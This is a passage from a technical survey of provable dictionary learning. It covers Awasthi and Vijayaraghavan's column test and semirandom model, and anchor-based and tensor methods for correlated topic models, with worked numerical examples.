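over fresh samples y. If u and v both contain feature i, the samples y that contain it tend to receive large weights of the same sign. These samples make M large in the direction of aᵢ, and its top singular vector should be close to that column.

Write βᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, u⟩ and β′ᵢ = ⟨aᵢ, v⟩. These are close to the coefficients of feature i in the two samples. For values of +1 and −1,

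M = Σᵢ pᵢβᵢβ′ᵢ aᵢaᵢᵀ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ pᵢⱼ [ βᵢβ′ᵢ aⱼaⱼᵀ + (βᵢβ′ⱼ + β′ᵢβⱼ) aᵢaⱼᵀ ].

In the first sum, only the features that u and v share have large terms, of order k/m. The second sum is an error due to co-occurrence, and its coefficient pᵢⱼ is the average of xᵢ²xⱼ². The proof bounds this error by a constant times k · max pᵢⱼ, because the vectors β and β′ have lengths of order at most √k when m is proportional to n. The error must be smaller than the main term by a factor of about log m, and the initialisation needs the pairwise condition for this. If pairs occur together with probability of order k²/m², the error is of order k³/m², which is small enough when k is below roughly √(m/log m).

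Up to constants, the bound on this error requires only that conditional co-occurrence be below 1/(k log m). For m = 10,000 and k = 20, that is about 0.005, or a lift of 2.7. The limit is strict because the bound assumes every pair is as dependent as the most dependent pair.

The algorithm accepts the top singular vector if the largest singular value is of order k/m and the second is smaller by a factor of about log m. This test is meant to select pairs of samples that share exactly one feature. In example (a), two samples that share a given feature share another only about 4 percent of the time. The method repeats this for many pairs of samples and merges vectors that are close, so it doesn't need m as an input. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan later generalised the weighting to supports chosen by an adversary.

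The following table shows the outcome of the test for the linked pair and the family, again with orthonormal columns and no other features. Where u and v share two features, the entries hold when those features have the same relative sign in both samples. If the relative signs differ, the two largest singular values are equal and the test rejects the pair.

| Example | What u and v contain | Second singular value divided by first | Top direction |
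|---|---|---|---|
| (b) | both contain feature 1, neither contains 2 | c | a₁ |
| (b) | both contain 1, one also contains 2 | 0.09 at c = 0.1, 0.15 at c = 0.5 | 6 degrees from a₁ at c = 0.1, 32 at c = 0.5 |
| (b) | both contain 1 and 2 | (1 − c)/(1 + 3c) | sum or difference of a₁ and a₂ |
| (c) | both contain the parent, with different children | 0.33 | 35 degrees from the parent |
| (c) | both contain the parent and the same child | 0.22 | 38 degrees from the parent |

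The paper doesn't specify the constant in the test, but 1/log m is about 0.1 for m = 10,000. With a cutoff of 0.1, the method finds the linked features up to c of about 0.12, and the later updates can correct the small tilt. For c between about 0.12 and 0.65, it rejects every choice of u and v from these two features. Above about 0.65, it starts to accept directions close to their sum or difference. For the linked pair, the initialisation therefore fails at a much smaller c than the updates do.

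In example (c), the test rejects every choice of u and v, so the initial dictionary contains none of the three features, whereas the clustering algorithm found the parent. A parent with twenty equally frequent children would pass the test, with a tilt of about 4 degrees, but its children would still be missing, for the same reason as in clustering. The updates would keep a child's column near the right direction once it was there, but this initialisation can't produce such a column.

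### Unequal frequencies

The update above learns each column bᵢ at a rate proportional to the frequency of feature i, because all columns use the same η. A feature a hundred times rarer than another needs about a hundred times as many steps, which is why the theorem requires all frequencies to be of the same order. Ruetz and Schnass drop this requirement. To their knowledge, their theorem is the first in dictionary learning that does not assume roughly uniform supports.

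They draw supports by rejective sampling. Each feature i is first included independently with its own probability qᵢ, where the qᵢ add up to k. If the resulting set has exactly k features, it becomes the support. Otherwise it is discarded and the draw starts again. A support I therefore has probability proportional to

∏_{i∈I} qᵢ · ∏_{j∉I} (1 − qⱼ).

Because of the rejections, the final frequency pᵢ differs slightly from qᵢ unless all the qᵢ are equal. The theorem requires every qᵢ to be at most 1/6, which keeps the difference small but rules out a parent that is active in half of the samples.

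The result covers MOD and ODL, and ODL is also an approximate form of K-SVD. Both estimate a sample's support by choosing the k current columns that have the largest inner products with it, then compute the coefficients by least squares. MOD updates the whole dictionary with another least-squares fit. ODL takes a gradient step for each column, with a step size that depends on how much the samples use that column. Before normalisation, ODL's new column is approximately the true column multiplied by its frequency and some constants. Rescaling it to length 1 removes the frequency, so rare features converge as fast as common ones if there are enough samples.

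Ruetz and Schnass allow an initial distance from the true dictionary of order 1/log m, measured both by the worst column and by a norm of the whole error that gives frequent features more weight. Each iteration reduces this distance to at most 3/4 of its previous value until it reaches the target accuracy. Earlier work on MOD required the columns to start within about 1/k² of the true ones. Ruetz and Schnass also allow larger initial errors, with estimates almost orthogonal to their targets, if each estimate's overlap with its own true column exceeds all overlaps between estimates and other true columns by a factor of order log m.

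The guarantee requires a number of samples per iteration that grows with the inverse cube of the rarest feature's frequency, so halving that frequency multiplies the requirement by eight. Ruetz and Schnass expect that an exponent of 3/2 instead of 3 would be enough, which would make the factor about 2.8.

When features are equally frequent and the dictionary's columns spread evenly over all directions, these guarantees allow about n/log m active features, far more than √n. This works because a nearly random support rarely contains columns that are hard to tell apart. The few supports that do contain such columns limit accuracy, even with unlimited data. If related features had similar columns and often occurred together, such supports would be common.

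Rejective sampling allows very different frequencies but almost no dependence. The probability that two features occur together never exceeds the product of their frequencies, so the lift is at most 1. A parent can be a hundred times as frequent as its child, but the child can't occur mainly when the parent does. Of the three examples, the model covers only the fixed-size version of (a). No choice of the qᵢ produces the family, or the linked pair with c above 0.002.

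The proof uses this limit to approximate the average product of true and estimated coefficients by a diagonal matrix. The entry for two different features is proportional to their joint probability times the overlap between one feature's true column and the other's estimate. Ruetz and Schnass can neglect these entries because joint probabilities are much smaller than single frequencies. In example (c), the joint probability of parent and child equals the child's own frequency, so the entry is small only if the overlap is small. Ruetz and Schnass leave models with specified pair probabilities to future work, and give the example of wavelets in natural images, which tend to appear together when they are close in space.

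## Nearly arbitrary supports: a test for true columns and the semirandom model

All the guarantees so far require limits on how often features occur together. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan asked whether an efficient algorithm could allow essentially arbitrary supports. Some restriction is necessary, since no method can find a column that almost no sample contains, and two features that always occur together may be impossible to separate. They leave most supports unrestricted and require only that a small fraction of the samples have random supports.

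The algorithm tests whether a given direction is a column of the dictionary. The test uses the distribution of individual samples along that direction rather than an average, so a few informative samples can determine the result even when badly chosen ones far outnumber them.

### The test

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan assume that the active values are independent of each other once the support is fixed, symmetric around zero, and between 1 and a constant C in size. Sizes close to 1 must have a non-negligible probability. Values of +1 and −1 and sizes spread evenly between 1 and C both meet these assumptions.

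For a unit vector z, the test computes |⟨z, y⟩| for every sample. If z is the column aᵢ, then

⟨aᵢ, y⟩ = xᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩xⱼ.

If the dictionary satisfies RIP at sparsity k with a small constant δ, the squares ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩² over the other active features add up to at most 2δ + δ². Random signs then keep the sum on the right small, so the values of |⟨aᵢ, y⟩| cluster near 0 when feature i is inactive and near |xᵢ| when it is active. For 20 active features and a random dictionary in 4,096 dimensions, the sum has a standard deviation of about 0.07, compared with 0.31 for the quantity the clustering algorithms use, the inner product of two samples, when the samples have no active features in common.

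The test accepts z if two things hold for a small tolerance η:

- |⟨z, y⟩| lies between 1 − η and C(1 + η) in a non-negligible fraction of samples.
- Almost all other samples have |⟨z, y⟩| of at most Cη.

It then averages the samples y with ⟨z, y⟩ ≥ 1/2 and rescales the average to length 1. If z is close to aᵢ, nearly all of these samples contain feature i with the same sign. The other features cancel, so the average points along aᵢ, and its error can be as small as any inverse polynomial in n. This holds however strongly the occurrence of feature i depends on the other features, because the cancellation requires only that their signs are independent.

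### Why false directions fail

Write αᵢ = ⟨z, aᵢ⟩ for the weight of z on column i. For a sample with support S,

⟨z, y⟩ = Σ_{i∈S} αᵢxᵢ.

Suppose first that z is far from every column and all its weights are small. We need to show that if this sum is sometimes close to 1, it also takes values between 0 and 1 fairly often. A central limit theorem is precise enough to prove this only if the sum is often close to 1. Its error is of order 1/√k, or about 0.22 for k = 20, while a rare feature may be active in only 0.2 percent of the samples.

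Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan use the random signs directly. They fix the support, take any values for which the sum is close to 1, and flip the sign of each value with probability 1/3. The expected sum drops to about 1/3, because each term keeps its sign only two thirds of the time. If the standard deviation of the original sum is much smaller than 1, the new sum is close to 1/3 at least half the time. The flipped values have the same distribution as the original ones, so if the sum is close to 1 with probability κ, it is close to 1/3 with probability at least κ/2. The published proof covers a range of fractions, not just 1/3. If the standard deviation is larger, the sum is close to 1 often enough for the central limit theorem to work.

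The argument applies to each support separately, so summing over supports gives the same conclusion for any distribution of them. This part of the proof therefore needs no limit on the dependence between features. It also allows almost as many active features as dimensions, up to a power of log m.

The test does need random signs. Suppose there are 10,000 orthonormal columns and every sample contains exactly 100 features, each with value 1. The direction (a₁ + … + a₁₀₀₀₀)/100 then has inner product exactly 1 with every sample, so the test accepts it as a feature that is always active. With random signs, the inner products would have a standard deviation of only 0.1 and almost never come close to 1, so the test would reject it.

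A direction may also have a few large weights, as do the sum and difference of two linked features. If feature values are +1 or −1, the direction (a₁ + a₂)/√2 has an inner product of 0.71 in absolute value with samples that contain only one of the two, which lies in the gap between the clusters. To use the same idea for every z, the proof needs samples that contain exactly one of the heavily weighted features. RIP limits the number of such features to order 1/η², which is a power of log m. The test is therefore reliable under what we can call the separation condition: for every feature i and every set T of at most about 1/η² other features, at least a fraction q_min of the samples contain i and no feature in T.

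### Recovery from polynomially many samples

This gives an identifiability theorem. One can place a fine grid over all unit vectors, run the test on each grid point, and merge nearby accepted vectors. The running time is exponential in n because the grid has exponentially many points, but the number of samples stays polynomial. The probability that the test fails at one grid point shrinks exponentially with the number of samples, so a number of samples proportional to n, among other factors, is enough to make the test correct at all points at once. The full bound is of order knm/q_min, multiplied by powers of log m and by factors that depend on the desired accuracy and on how often values close to 1 occur.

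Example (b) satisfies the separation condition for every c below 1. Feature 1 occurs without feature 2 in a fraction 0.002(1 − c) of the samples, and requiring a few unrelated features to be absent too barely changes this fraction. The required number of samples therefore grows like 1/(1 − c), and at c = 0.99 it is about a hundred times as large as for independent features. The clustering theorems allowed conditional co-occurrence only up to roughly 1 percent in 10,000 dimensions.

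For values of exactly +1 and −1, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove recovery under a different condition. Every three features must occur together in at least a fraction q₀ of the samples, where q₀ may be as small as an inverse polynomial in n. This triple condition sets a lower limit on co-occurrence, whereas the theorems in the previous sections mainly set upper limits.

Knowing the exact size of the values already rules out most false directions, because the test can now reject z if |⟨z, y⟩| is often well above 1. A case analysis shows that the only false directions left have weights of about 1/2 on a few features, at most four, since the squared weights over any k columns add up to at most about 1.

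Suppose z has weight 1/2 on each of a₁ and a₂ and spreads the rest of its length thinly over other directions. If the two features always occur together, their contribution to ⟨z, y⟩ is 0, +1 or −1, as for a true column. The modified test therefore also averages the samples in which ⟨z, y⟩ is close to 1, and rejects the direction if the length of this average exceeds 1.1. The average has length 1 for a true column, but for z it is a₁ + a₂, whose length is √2 if the columns are orthogonal.

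With three weights of 1/2, a sample that contains all three features gives 3/2 or −3/2 a quarter of the time, which is outside the accepted range. The proof uses the triple condition here.

Example (b) satisfies the triple condition even at c = 1, because the twins sometimes occur together with any third feature. The twins are impossible to separate if their values are Gaussian, but they are identifiable if their values are known to be +1 or −1. A unit vector in their plane has inner products of size |cos φ + sin φ| and |cos φ − sin φ| with the samples that contain the pair. The squares of these sizes add up to 2, so if one size is 0, the other is √2. Both are 1 only at the true columns.

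### Pairs are not enough

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan also show that the triple condition can't be weakened to pairs. Their counterexample uses four orthonormal columns a₁, …, a₄ and a second set of orthonormal vectors:

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄)/2

b₂ = (a₁ + a₂ − a₃ − a₄)/2

b₃ = (a₁ − a₂ − a₃ + a₄)/2

b₄ = (a₁ − a₂ + a₃ − a₄)/2

Every sample contains exactly two of the four features, and all six pairs are equally likely. The remaining k − 2 active features come from the rest of the dictionary at random. Every sum or difference of two a's is then also a sum or difference of two b's:

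| Pair | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| a₁, a₂ | b₁ + b₂ | b₃ + b₄ |
| a₁, a₃ | b₁ + b₄ | b₂ + b₃ |
| a₁, a₄ | b₁ + b₃ | b₂ + b₄ |
| a₂, a₃ | b₁ − b₃ | b₂ − b₄ |
| a₂, a₄ | b₁ − b₄ | b₂ − b₃ |
| a₃, a₄ | b₁ − b₂ | b₄ − b₃ |

The table contains each pair of b's exactly once with equal signs and once with opposite signs. With random signs, all the combinations are equally likely, so a dictionary with the b's in place of the a's produces the same distribution of samples. The samples still have the same number of active features, again with values +1 and −1. No amount of data or computing time can show which dictionary is correct.

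Each of the four features is active in half of the samples, and each pair occurs together in a sixth of them. The lift is 2/3, so these features occur together less often than they would if they were independent. The conditional co-occurrence is 1/3, the value at which the fourth moment of a linked pair became flat. Here the fourth moment is the same in every direction of the four-dimensional space.

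The counterexample also works for rare features, which the published version does not cover. If the group contributes two of its features to 0.4 percent of the samples and none to the rest, each feature has a frequency of 0.002, as in our examples. The lift rises to 167, but the conditional co-occurrence remains 1/3 and the two dictionaries are still indistinguishable. A theorem for values of +1 and −1 that restricts only pairs of features must therefore require conditional co-occurrence below 1/3. To allow 1/3 or more, it needs some condition on larger groups or on features occurring alone.

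With several such groups, the number of possible dictionaries multiplies. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan note that it can be exponential in k. It can be much larger when the groups are rare. For example, a dictionary of 10,000 orthonormal columns could consist of 2,500 independent groups of this kind, with 20 active features per sample on average. At least 2²⁵⁰⁰ dictionaries would then fit the data.

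Either of the two conditions removes the ambiguity. If a sample contains three of the features, we get

a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = (3b₁ + b₂ − b₃ + b₄)/2,

which needs four active b's, and their values do not have size 1. A sample with a₁ alone would need all four b's as well, each with value 1/2.

### Earlier theorems without random values

Older identifiability theorems don't assume random signs, but they require many different supports. According to Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, deterministic results such as the one by Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) need every possible support to appear at least once, which takes on the order of mᵏ samples. Hillar and Sommer also require every support. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) points out that Hillar and Sommer's condition on the coefficients implies the one in the 2006 theorem, and that their result doesn't improve on the earlier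 bound in the deterministic, low-rank setting.

The triple condition requires much less. For m = 10,000 there are about 1.7 × 10¹¹ triples, and a sample with 20 active features contains 1,140 of them. Covering every triple once therefore takes at least about 150 million samples, while covering every support takes about 4 × 10⁶¹.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, reduced the requirement on supports without relying on random values. They gave conditions under which some or all of the columns are recoverable even if only a polynomial number of different supports appear. Their guarantees also cover noisy data and restrict only the maximum size of the alternative dictionary. These guarantees again concern which dictionaries fit the data, and they don't give a fast way to find one.

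### The semirandom model

To get a polynomial-time algorithm, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan need more than the separation condition. They assume that the data arise in the following steps:

1. A fraction β of the samples get random supports.
2. An adversary, who can see these supports, chooses the supports of all other samples. Each may contain any features, up to k of them.
3. Every active feature in every sample gets an independent random value.
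4. A random shuffle mixes the samples, so nothing marks the ones with random supports.

The supports in step 1 need not be fully independent. Each feature has frequency k/m, and its probability of being active may rise by at most a constant factor τ given that up to about log m other features are active. For pairs, this is the same kind of limit on lift as in the clustering theorem for class Γ, but it applies only to the random portion.

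The adversary can't alter the dictionary or the values, so every sample it adds is a sparse combination of the true columns. The added samples provide more information about the dictionary, but they can break an algorithm that worked without them. *Semi-Random Sparse Recovery in Nearly-Linear Time* (2022) studies a similar adversary for the easier problem of recovering a sparse vector when the matrix is known. It argues that such a failure suggests an algorithm may also be unreliable on real data.

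Example (b) fits the semirandom model. Suppose the linked features always occur together in the adversary's samples and are independent in the random ones. Then the conditional co-occurrence over all samples is c = 1 − 0.998β, so c = 0.99 corresponds to a random fraction β of about 1 percent.

Most of the earlier methods use statistics of the whole dataset, so the adversary can distort their results. The initialisation of Arora, Ge and colleagues, which weights samples by their inner products with two chosen samples, can also fail when a set T of features occurs together most of the time. The weighted matrix can then be close to rank one while its main direction is the sum of all the columns in T, so the acceptance test would accept a false column. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's column test rejects such a direction, whatever procedure produced it.

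### Producing candidates

An algorithm cannot try every direction on a grid, so it needs a short list of candidates that includes the true columns. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan choose an odd number of samples u₁, …, u_r, at least 15 in the proof, and compute

v = E[⟨y, u₁⟩⟨y, u₂⟩ … ⟨y, u_r⟩ y]

over fresh samples y. Suppose that all the chosen samples come from the random portion and contain feature i with a positive sign. If y also contains this feature, each inner product is roughly xᵢ. Their product multiplied by y then contributes an even power of xᵢ along aᵢ, which can't cancel. The vector v should therefore be close to a multiple of aᵢ.

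The remaining terms are hard to bound because the samples y come mostly from the adversary. The proof can use little more than the fact that no sample has more than k active features. The conditional co-occurrences of feature i with all other features therefore add up to less than k, but k − 1 of them may be 1. The error stays small because the chosen samples are random and any given feature is rarely active in them.

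Standard concentration inequalities don't take advantage of this rarity. For one of the error terms, the Hanson-Wright inequality gives a bound of order √m, while the actual size is of order k/√m. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are 100 and 0.2 when m = 10,000 and k = 20. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove a new inequality for polynomials in variables that are usually zero, which gives the smaller kind of bound.

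Since nothing identifies the random samples, the algorithm tries every choice of 15 from a pool and runs the column test on each candidate. This takes polynomial time but is impractical. If a feature has a frequency of 0.002 and is positive in half of its occurrences, it takes about 15,000 random samples to get 15 in which it is positive. There are more than 10⁵⁰ ways to choose 15 samples from 15,000.

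The adversary can also make some features much more common than others, so the candidate step finds only columns whose frequency is within a factor of log m of the highest. To find the others, the algorithm gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1 so that no column found so far has a weighted frequency above about k/m. Such weights exist, since giving the random samples weight 1 and the rest weight 0 would work, and a linear program can find some without identifying the random samples. Because each sample has k active features, at least one missing column must then have a weighted frequency of about k/m or more. The algorithm draws a new dataset according to the weights, finds that column, and repeats this up to m times.

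### What the theorem guarantees

For an incoherent dictionary, the algorithm recovers every column to any desired accuracy in polynomial time. When m is close to n and the columns spread evenly over all directions, the number of active features can be about √n, up to logarithmic factors. A smaller β increases the required number of samples, which is polynomial in 1/β, but does not affect the sparsity limit or the accuracy. The algorithm also tolerates a small error in each sample.

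The weighting step is one reason for the √n limit. The algorithm must determine which known features a sample contains without the result depending on the random values. Otherwise it would select samples partly by their values, and the values in the new dataset would no longer be independent. The algorithm treats feature i as active if the inner product of y with the estimated column has size at least 1/2. Incoherence makes this rule correct for every choice of values only if k is at most √n/(8Cμ). The bound on the error in v also requires k to be well below √m.

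The sparsity limit has log²(nm) raised to the sixteenth power in its denominator. This factor is about 10⁴⁰ for n = m = 10,000, so the theorem guarantees nothing at any realistic size. It matters because it shows that polynomial-time recovery doesn't require a limit on dependence across the whole dataset.

When β = 1, all supports are random, and the same method handles more active features, up to about n^(2/3). Without logarithmic factors, this is 464 instead of 100 for n = 10,000. Every feature has the same frequency, so the weighting step is unnecessary. The samples y also have random supports, and each additional feature in a joint probability contributes a factor of at most τk/m, which makes the error terms much smaller. At this sparsity, incoherence no longer implies RIP, so the theorem assumes both. Earlier polynomial-time algorithms with high accuracy reached √n, and Novikov and White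 later reached almost n, again only for random supports.

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm for the semirandom model could also allow nearly n active features. They asked the same question about data that satisfy only the conditions of their identifiability theorems.

### The family with and without random samples

Example (c) fails both conditions. The two children never occur together, so no sample contains both of them and a third feature. Neither child occurs without the parent, and the parent always occurs with one of its children, so all three features fail the separation condition.

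The columns may still be identifiable, since both conditions are only sufficient. Suppose the columns are orthonormal, the values are +1 and −1, and z has weight α on the parent and weights α₁ and α₂ on the children. Apart from small contributions of other features, z's inner products with the family's samples have sizes |α ± α₁| and |α ± α₂|. z passes the test only if all of these are close to 0 or 1. The three true columns pass, but so does a direction with a weight of 1/2 on each of the three features, if it spreads the rest of its length thinly. The length check rejects this direction, because the average of the samples whose inner products with it are near 1 is the parent's column plus half of each child's, which has length 1.22. An exhaustive search would therefore find the parent and both children.

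This result depends on knowing that all values have size 1. If the test allows sizes up to C = 2 and has no length check, it also accepts

(a_parent + a_child1 + a_child2)/√3,

whose inner products with the family's samples are 0 or 1.15 in size. The averaging step then returns (2a_parent + a_child1 + a_child2)/√6, the same mixture that the clustering algorithm produced for features that are never negative. If the actual values were spread evenly between 1 and 2, the inner products would fall between the clusters often enough for the test to reject the mixture.

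The polynomial-time algorithm misses both children, as clustering did, even when values of +1 and −1 are known, because it doesn't generate the right candidates. Every sample that contains a child also contains the parent. If we leave out the other features, every nonzero candidate produced by any choice of u₁, …, u_r from the family has at least as much weight on the parent as on either child. Some choices give exactly the parent's column, so the algorithm can find the parent.

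Now suppose that one sample in a thousand has independent supports. In these samples, a child is active with probability 0.002 and almost always without its parent. If u₁, …, u_r all come from these samples and share a child with the same sign, the candidate is close to the child's column. Nearly all of the samples y that contain the child also contain the parent, but the sign of the parent's value is independent of the child's, so the parent's contribution averages to zero. The random samples also make the false mixture detectable, because any sample that contains only one of the three features has an inner product of size 0.58 with it.

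A lemma in the paper gives the number of random samples that restore the separation condition. For m = 10,000, k = 20 and sets T of two features, about 220,000 independent samples are enough for every feature to occur at least 55 times without any two given others. If these samples make up a thousandth of the data, the full dataset has 220 million samples. Restoring the triple condition takes far more, because the two siblings and a given third feature occur together in only 8 out of a billion independent samples, or once in 125 million on average. If the hierarchy has no exceptions, however, the data contain no samples of either kind, and collecting more of the same data won't help.

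## Topic models and non-negative factorisation: correlated features with anchors

The results so far mainly restrict how features occur together. Those in this section restrict the dictionary more and the coefficients less, and some allow almost any correlation between features. Most come from research on text.

A topic model is a dictionary A with no negative entries, whose n coordinates each stand for a word. Each column lists the probability of each word in one topic, so its entries add up to 1 instead of the column having length 1. Each document has a vector w of m topic proportions, which are non-negative and also add up to 1. For example, an article might be half politics, a third sports and a sixth entertainment. The proportions don't have to be sparse. The document's words are random draws from the distribution Aw.

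Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) is the task of recovering non-negative factors from their product. *Computing a Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2011) gives evidence that the general problem is hard, but solves it in polynomial time for separable dictionaries, which Donoho and Stodden defined in 2003. A dictionary is separable if every topic has an anchor word, which occurs in that topic and no other. "Soccer" could be an anchor for sports. Most sports articles may not contain the word, but any article that does must be partly about sports.

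### Tensor methods for topic models

If each document has a single topic, correlation between topics cannot arise. *Spectral Learning on Matrices and Tensors* (2020) uses this case to introduce tensor methods. The probability that three words of a document are i, j and l is

Σₖ πₖ Aᵢₖ Aⱼₖ Aₗₖ,

where πₖ is the frequency of topic k. This is a sum of rank-one terms, one per topic, just as the fourth cumulant is for independent features.

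Documents with several topics add cross terms, which a method can calculate and subtract if the form of the distribution of w is known. *A Spectral Algorithm for Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2012) does this for the most popular topic model, in which w follows a Dirichlet distribution, using only the statistics of word triples. Arabshahi (2016), in *Spectral Methods for Correlated Topic Models*, extends the approach to proportions made by drawing independent positive amounts and dividing them by their total, which allows more kinds of correlation. But dividing by the total doesn't change which amounts are zero, so the supports are still independent, and the model can't require jazz to be present whenever Coltrane is.

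### From word pairs to anchors to topics

Before their work on clustering, Arora, Ge and Moitra (2012), in *Learning Topic Models*, showed that anchors make assumptions of this kind unnecessary. Their algorithm uses only word pairs. Let R be the m × m matrix of averages E[wₖwₗ], which records how topics occur together. The probabilities of all word pairs then form the matrix

Q = ARAᵀ.

A single document is far too short to estimate its word distribution Aw from. But if the algorithm splits each document in half and multiplies the word counts of the two halves, the sampling errors average out over many documents.

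Arora, Ge and colleagues (2012), in *A Practical Algorithm for Topic Modeling with Provable Guarantees*, give the clearest account of the remaining steps:

1. Divide each row of Q by its sum. Row i now contains the probabilities of a second word, given that the first word is i.
2. Find the anchors. An anchor reveals the topic it came from, so its row describes documents as seen from that topic alone. Any other word may have come from several topics, and its row is a weighted average of the anchor rows. The anchor rows are therefore the corners of the region that all rows span.
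3. Write every other row as a weighted average of the anchor rows. The weights are the probabilities of each topic given the word, and Bayes' rule turns them into the probabilities of each word given the topic.

The original algorithm solves a linear program for every word to find the corners. The practical version repeatedly picks the row farthest from the span of the anchors already found, and runs much faster.

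### Why correlation does no harm

A small example shows what correlation changes. Take two equally common topics, economics and politics, and three words:

| Word | Economics | Politics |
|---|---|---|
| inflation | 0.4 | 0 |
| senator | 0 | 0.8 |
| budget | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If each document has one topic, R has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. If most documents mix the two, R might have 0.3 on the diagonal and 0.2 elsewhere. The table gives the normalised rows of Q in both cases, with the second words in the order inflation, senator, budget.

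| First word | One topic per document | Mixed documents |
|---|---|---|
| inflation | 0.40, 0, 0.60 | 0.24, 0.32, 0.44 |
| senator | 0, 0.80, 0.20 | 0.16, 0.48, 0.36 |
| budget | 0.30, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.22, 0.36, 0.42 |

Mixing the topics moves the two anchor rows closer together, but the row for "budget" still lies a quarter of the way from "inflation" to "senator", because a use of "budget" comes from economics with probability 3/4 in both cases. Step 3 therefore finds the same dictionary.

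Two topics that never share a document, each a blend of 72 percent of one true topic and 28 percent of the other, would produce exactly the same Q as the true topics. The anchor assumption rules out this alternative explanation of the word pairs from the mixed documents, because "inflation" would have probability 0.29 in one topic and 0.11 in the other, and neither topic would have an anchor.

Correlation increases the amount of data needed. The theorem's measure of correlation is γ, the smallest possible sum of the absolute values of the entries of vR, where each row of R is rescaled to sum to 1 and v is any vector whose entries have absolute values summing to 1. In the example, γ is 1 for documents with one topic and 0.2 for mixed ones. It would be 0 if every document were exactly half economics and half politics, because the two anchor rows would then be identical. R must therefore be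 well conditioned, but it doesn't need to be close to diagonal.

For an error of ε in each entry of the dictionary, the number of documents must be at least of order

a⁴m⁶ log n / (ε²p⁶γ²N) and a²m⁴ log m / γ².

Here N is the number of words per document, p is the smallest probability of an anchor in its own topic, and a is the ratio between the most and least common topics' average proportions. The mixed documents in the example need 25 times as many samples as the unmixed ones. The other factors are much larger, since m⁶/p⁶ alone is 10¹⁸ with 100 topics and p = 0.1. But N can be a small constant, and the algorithm also recovers R, so it learns how the topics are correlated.

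The guarantee assumes that a separable model generated the data. Arora and colleagues also prove that finding the most likely topics for an arbitrary set of documents is NP-hard, even with two topics and a separable dictionary.

### Strong correlation with a good start

Li and Liang (2017), in *Provable Alternating Gradient Descent for Non-negative Matrix Factorization with Strong Correlations*, keep the coefficients non-negative but require neither anchors nor a non-negative dictionary. Their algorithm needs an approximate dictionary A₀ to start from. It estimates the coefficients of a sample as

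z = φ(A₀⁺y),

where A₀⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of A₀ and φ sets every entry below a threshold to zero. It then moves the current dictionary B by a small multiple of (y − Bz)zᵀ. After many such steps, it replaces A₀ with the result and starts another stage.

If the estimated coefficients were exactly right, one step would change the average error of the dictionary to

(B − A)(I − ηE[xxᵀ]).

This is a regression with correlated explanatory variables. The correlation doesn't bias the result, and the error shrinks in every direction as long as E[xxᵀ] has no zero eigenvalue.

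The starting dictionary A₀ must have the form A(D + E), where A is the true dictionary, D is a diagonal matrix within 1/4 of the identity, and E mixes other true columns into each estimate but has norm below some constant. A₀⁺y is then (D + E)⁻¹x, which assigns small false coefficients to inactive features. The threshold removes most of them. Without the threshold, A₀ would reconstruct every sample perfectly and the algorithm would never change it. In the proof, each stage of the thresholded algorithm reduces E by a factor of 40.

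For coefficients of 0 and 1, the theorem guarantees any desired accuracy in polynomial time if

E[xᵢxⱼ] ≤ constant × kλ⁴ / (mr⁵)

for every two features. Here r is the largest possible sum of the coefficients in a sample, E[xᵢ²] is at most 2k/m, and no eigenvalue of E[xxᵀ] is below λk/m. For features with a frequency of order k/m, this limits conditional co-occurrence to a constant times λ⁴/r⁵. If r and λ stay fixed as the dictionary grows, that limit is itself a constant, whereas lift can grow in proportion to m.

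The word "strong" in the title applies only when very few features are active. At r = 20, r⁵ is 3.2 million. For random supports of fixed size, where features are nearly independent, Li and Liang state that the theorem covers up to about m^(1/6) active features. Ignoring the constant, this is fewer than 5 for m = 10,000, so even the fixed-size version of example (a) may fall outside the theorem.

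When coefficients can take values between 0 and 1, Li and Liang also assume that a nonzero coefficient is rarely small. Otherwise, every feature could always be present at a tiny level, which would add the same background vector to all samples, and no method could attribute it to the right columns. Their algorithm lowers its threshold from stage to stage, so that it first learns from the coefficients it can identify most reliably. The allowed correlation is smaller than when every coefficient is either 0 or 1.

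In the paper's experiments, the true dictionary had 100 topics from a collection of machine learning papers, and the coefficients came from a correlated topic model. The proposed algorithm converged steadily to the true topics. Two of four popular alternatives also converged, but more slowly, and both failed when the true dictionary had negative entries. All methods started from a slightly perturbed copy of the true dictionary, so the experiments don't show how to find such a starting point.

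### More topics than words

Separability requires at least as many words as topics, because each topic needs a word of its own. *Learning Topic Models and Latent Bayesian Networks Under Expansion Constraints* (2012) replaces anchors with the condition that, for any group of two or more topics, the number of different words they use must exceed the number of topics by at least the number of words in the largest topic. Topics can satisfy this without anchors, and can fail it even with them. Economics and politics in the example above each have an anchor, but together they use only three words, and the condition requires four. When the condition holds, the true columns are the sparsest vectors in their span, barring cancellations. This follows the argument of Spielman and colleagues, with the roles of the dictionary and the coefficients exchanged. The condition allows any correlation for which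 R is invertible, but it still requires at least as many words as topics.

Anandkumar, Hsu and colleagues (2013), in *When are Overcomplete Topic Models Identifiable?*, remove this limit by using the order of the words. In their persistent topic model, each run of t successive words comes from a single topic. For t = 2, a run is a pair of words, and the probability that topic k produces the pair (i, j) is AᵢₖAⱼₖ. These products form a new dictionary with n² rows and still only m columns. The probabilities of four successive words are

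(A ⊙ A) R (A ⊙ A)ᵀ,

where A ⊙ A is the new dictionary. It can have more rows than columns even if A doesn't, so the argument about sparsest vectors can apply again.

If every word had its own topic, as in ordinary topic models, the first two words could come from different topics, so the new dictionary would need a column for each of the m² pairs of topics. Longer word sequences would not help.

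The new columns also have a special form, because each one lists the products of a single vector's entries. A mixture of a few columns can't have this form, so Anandkumar and colleagues need the sparsity condition only for large groups of topics. Their theorem has three requirements:

- R is invertible.
- One can assign each topic t of the words it uses, so that no two topics get the same set.
- Any dᵗ columns of A are linearly independent, where d is the largest number of words in any topic.

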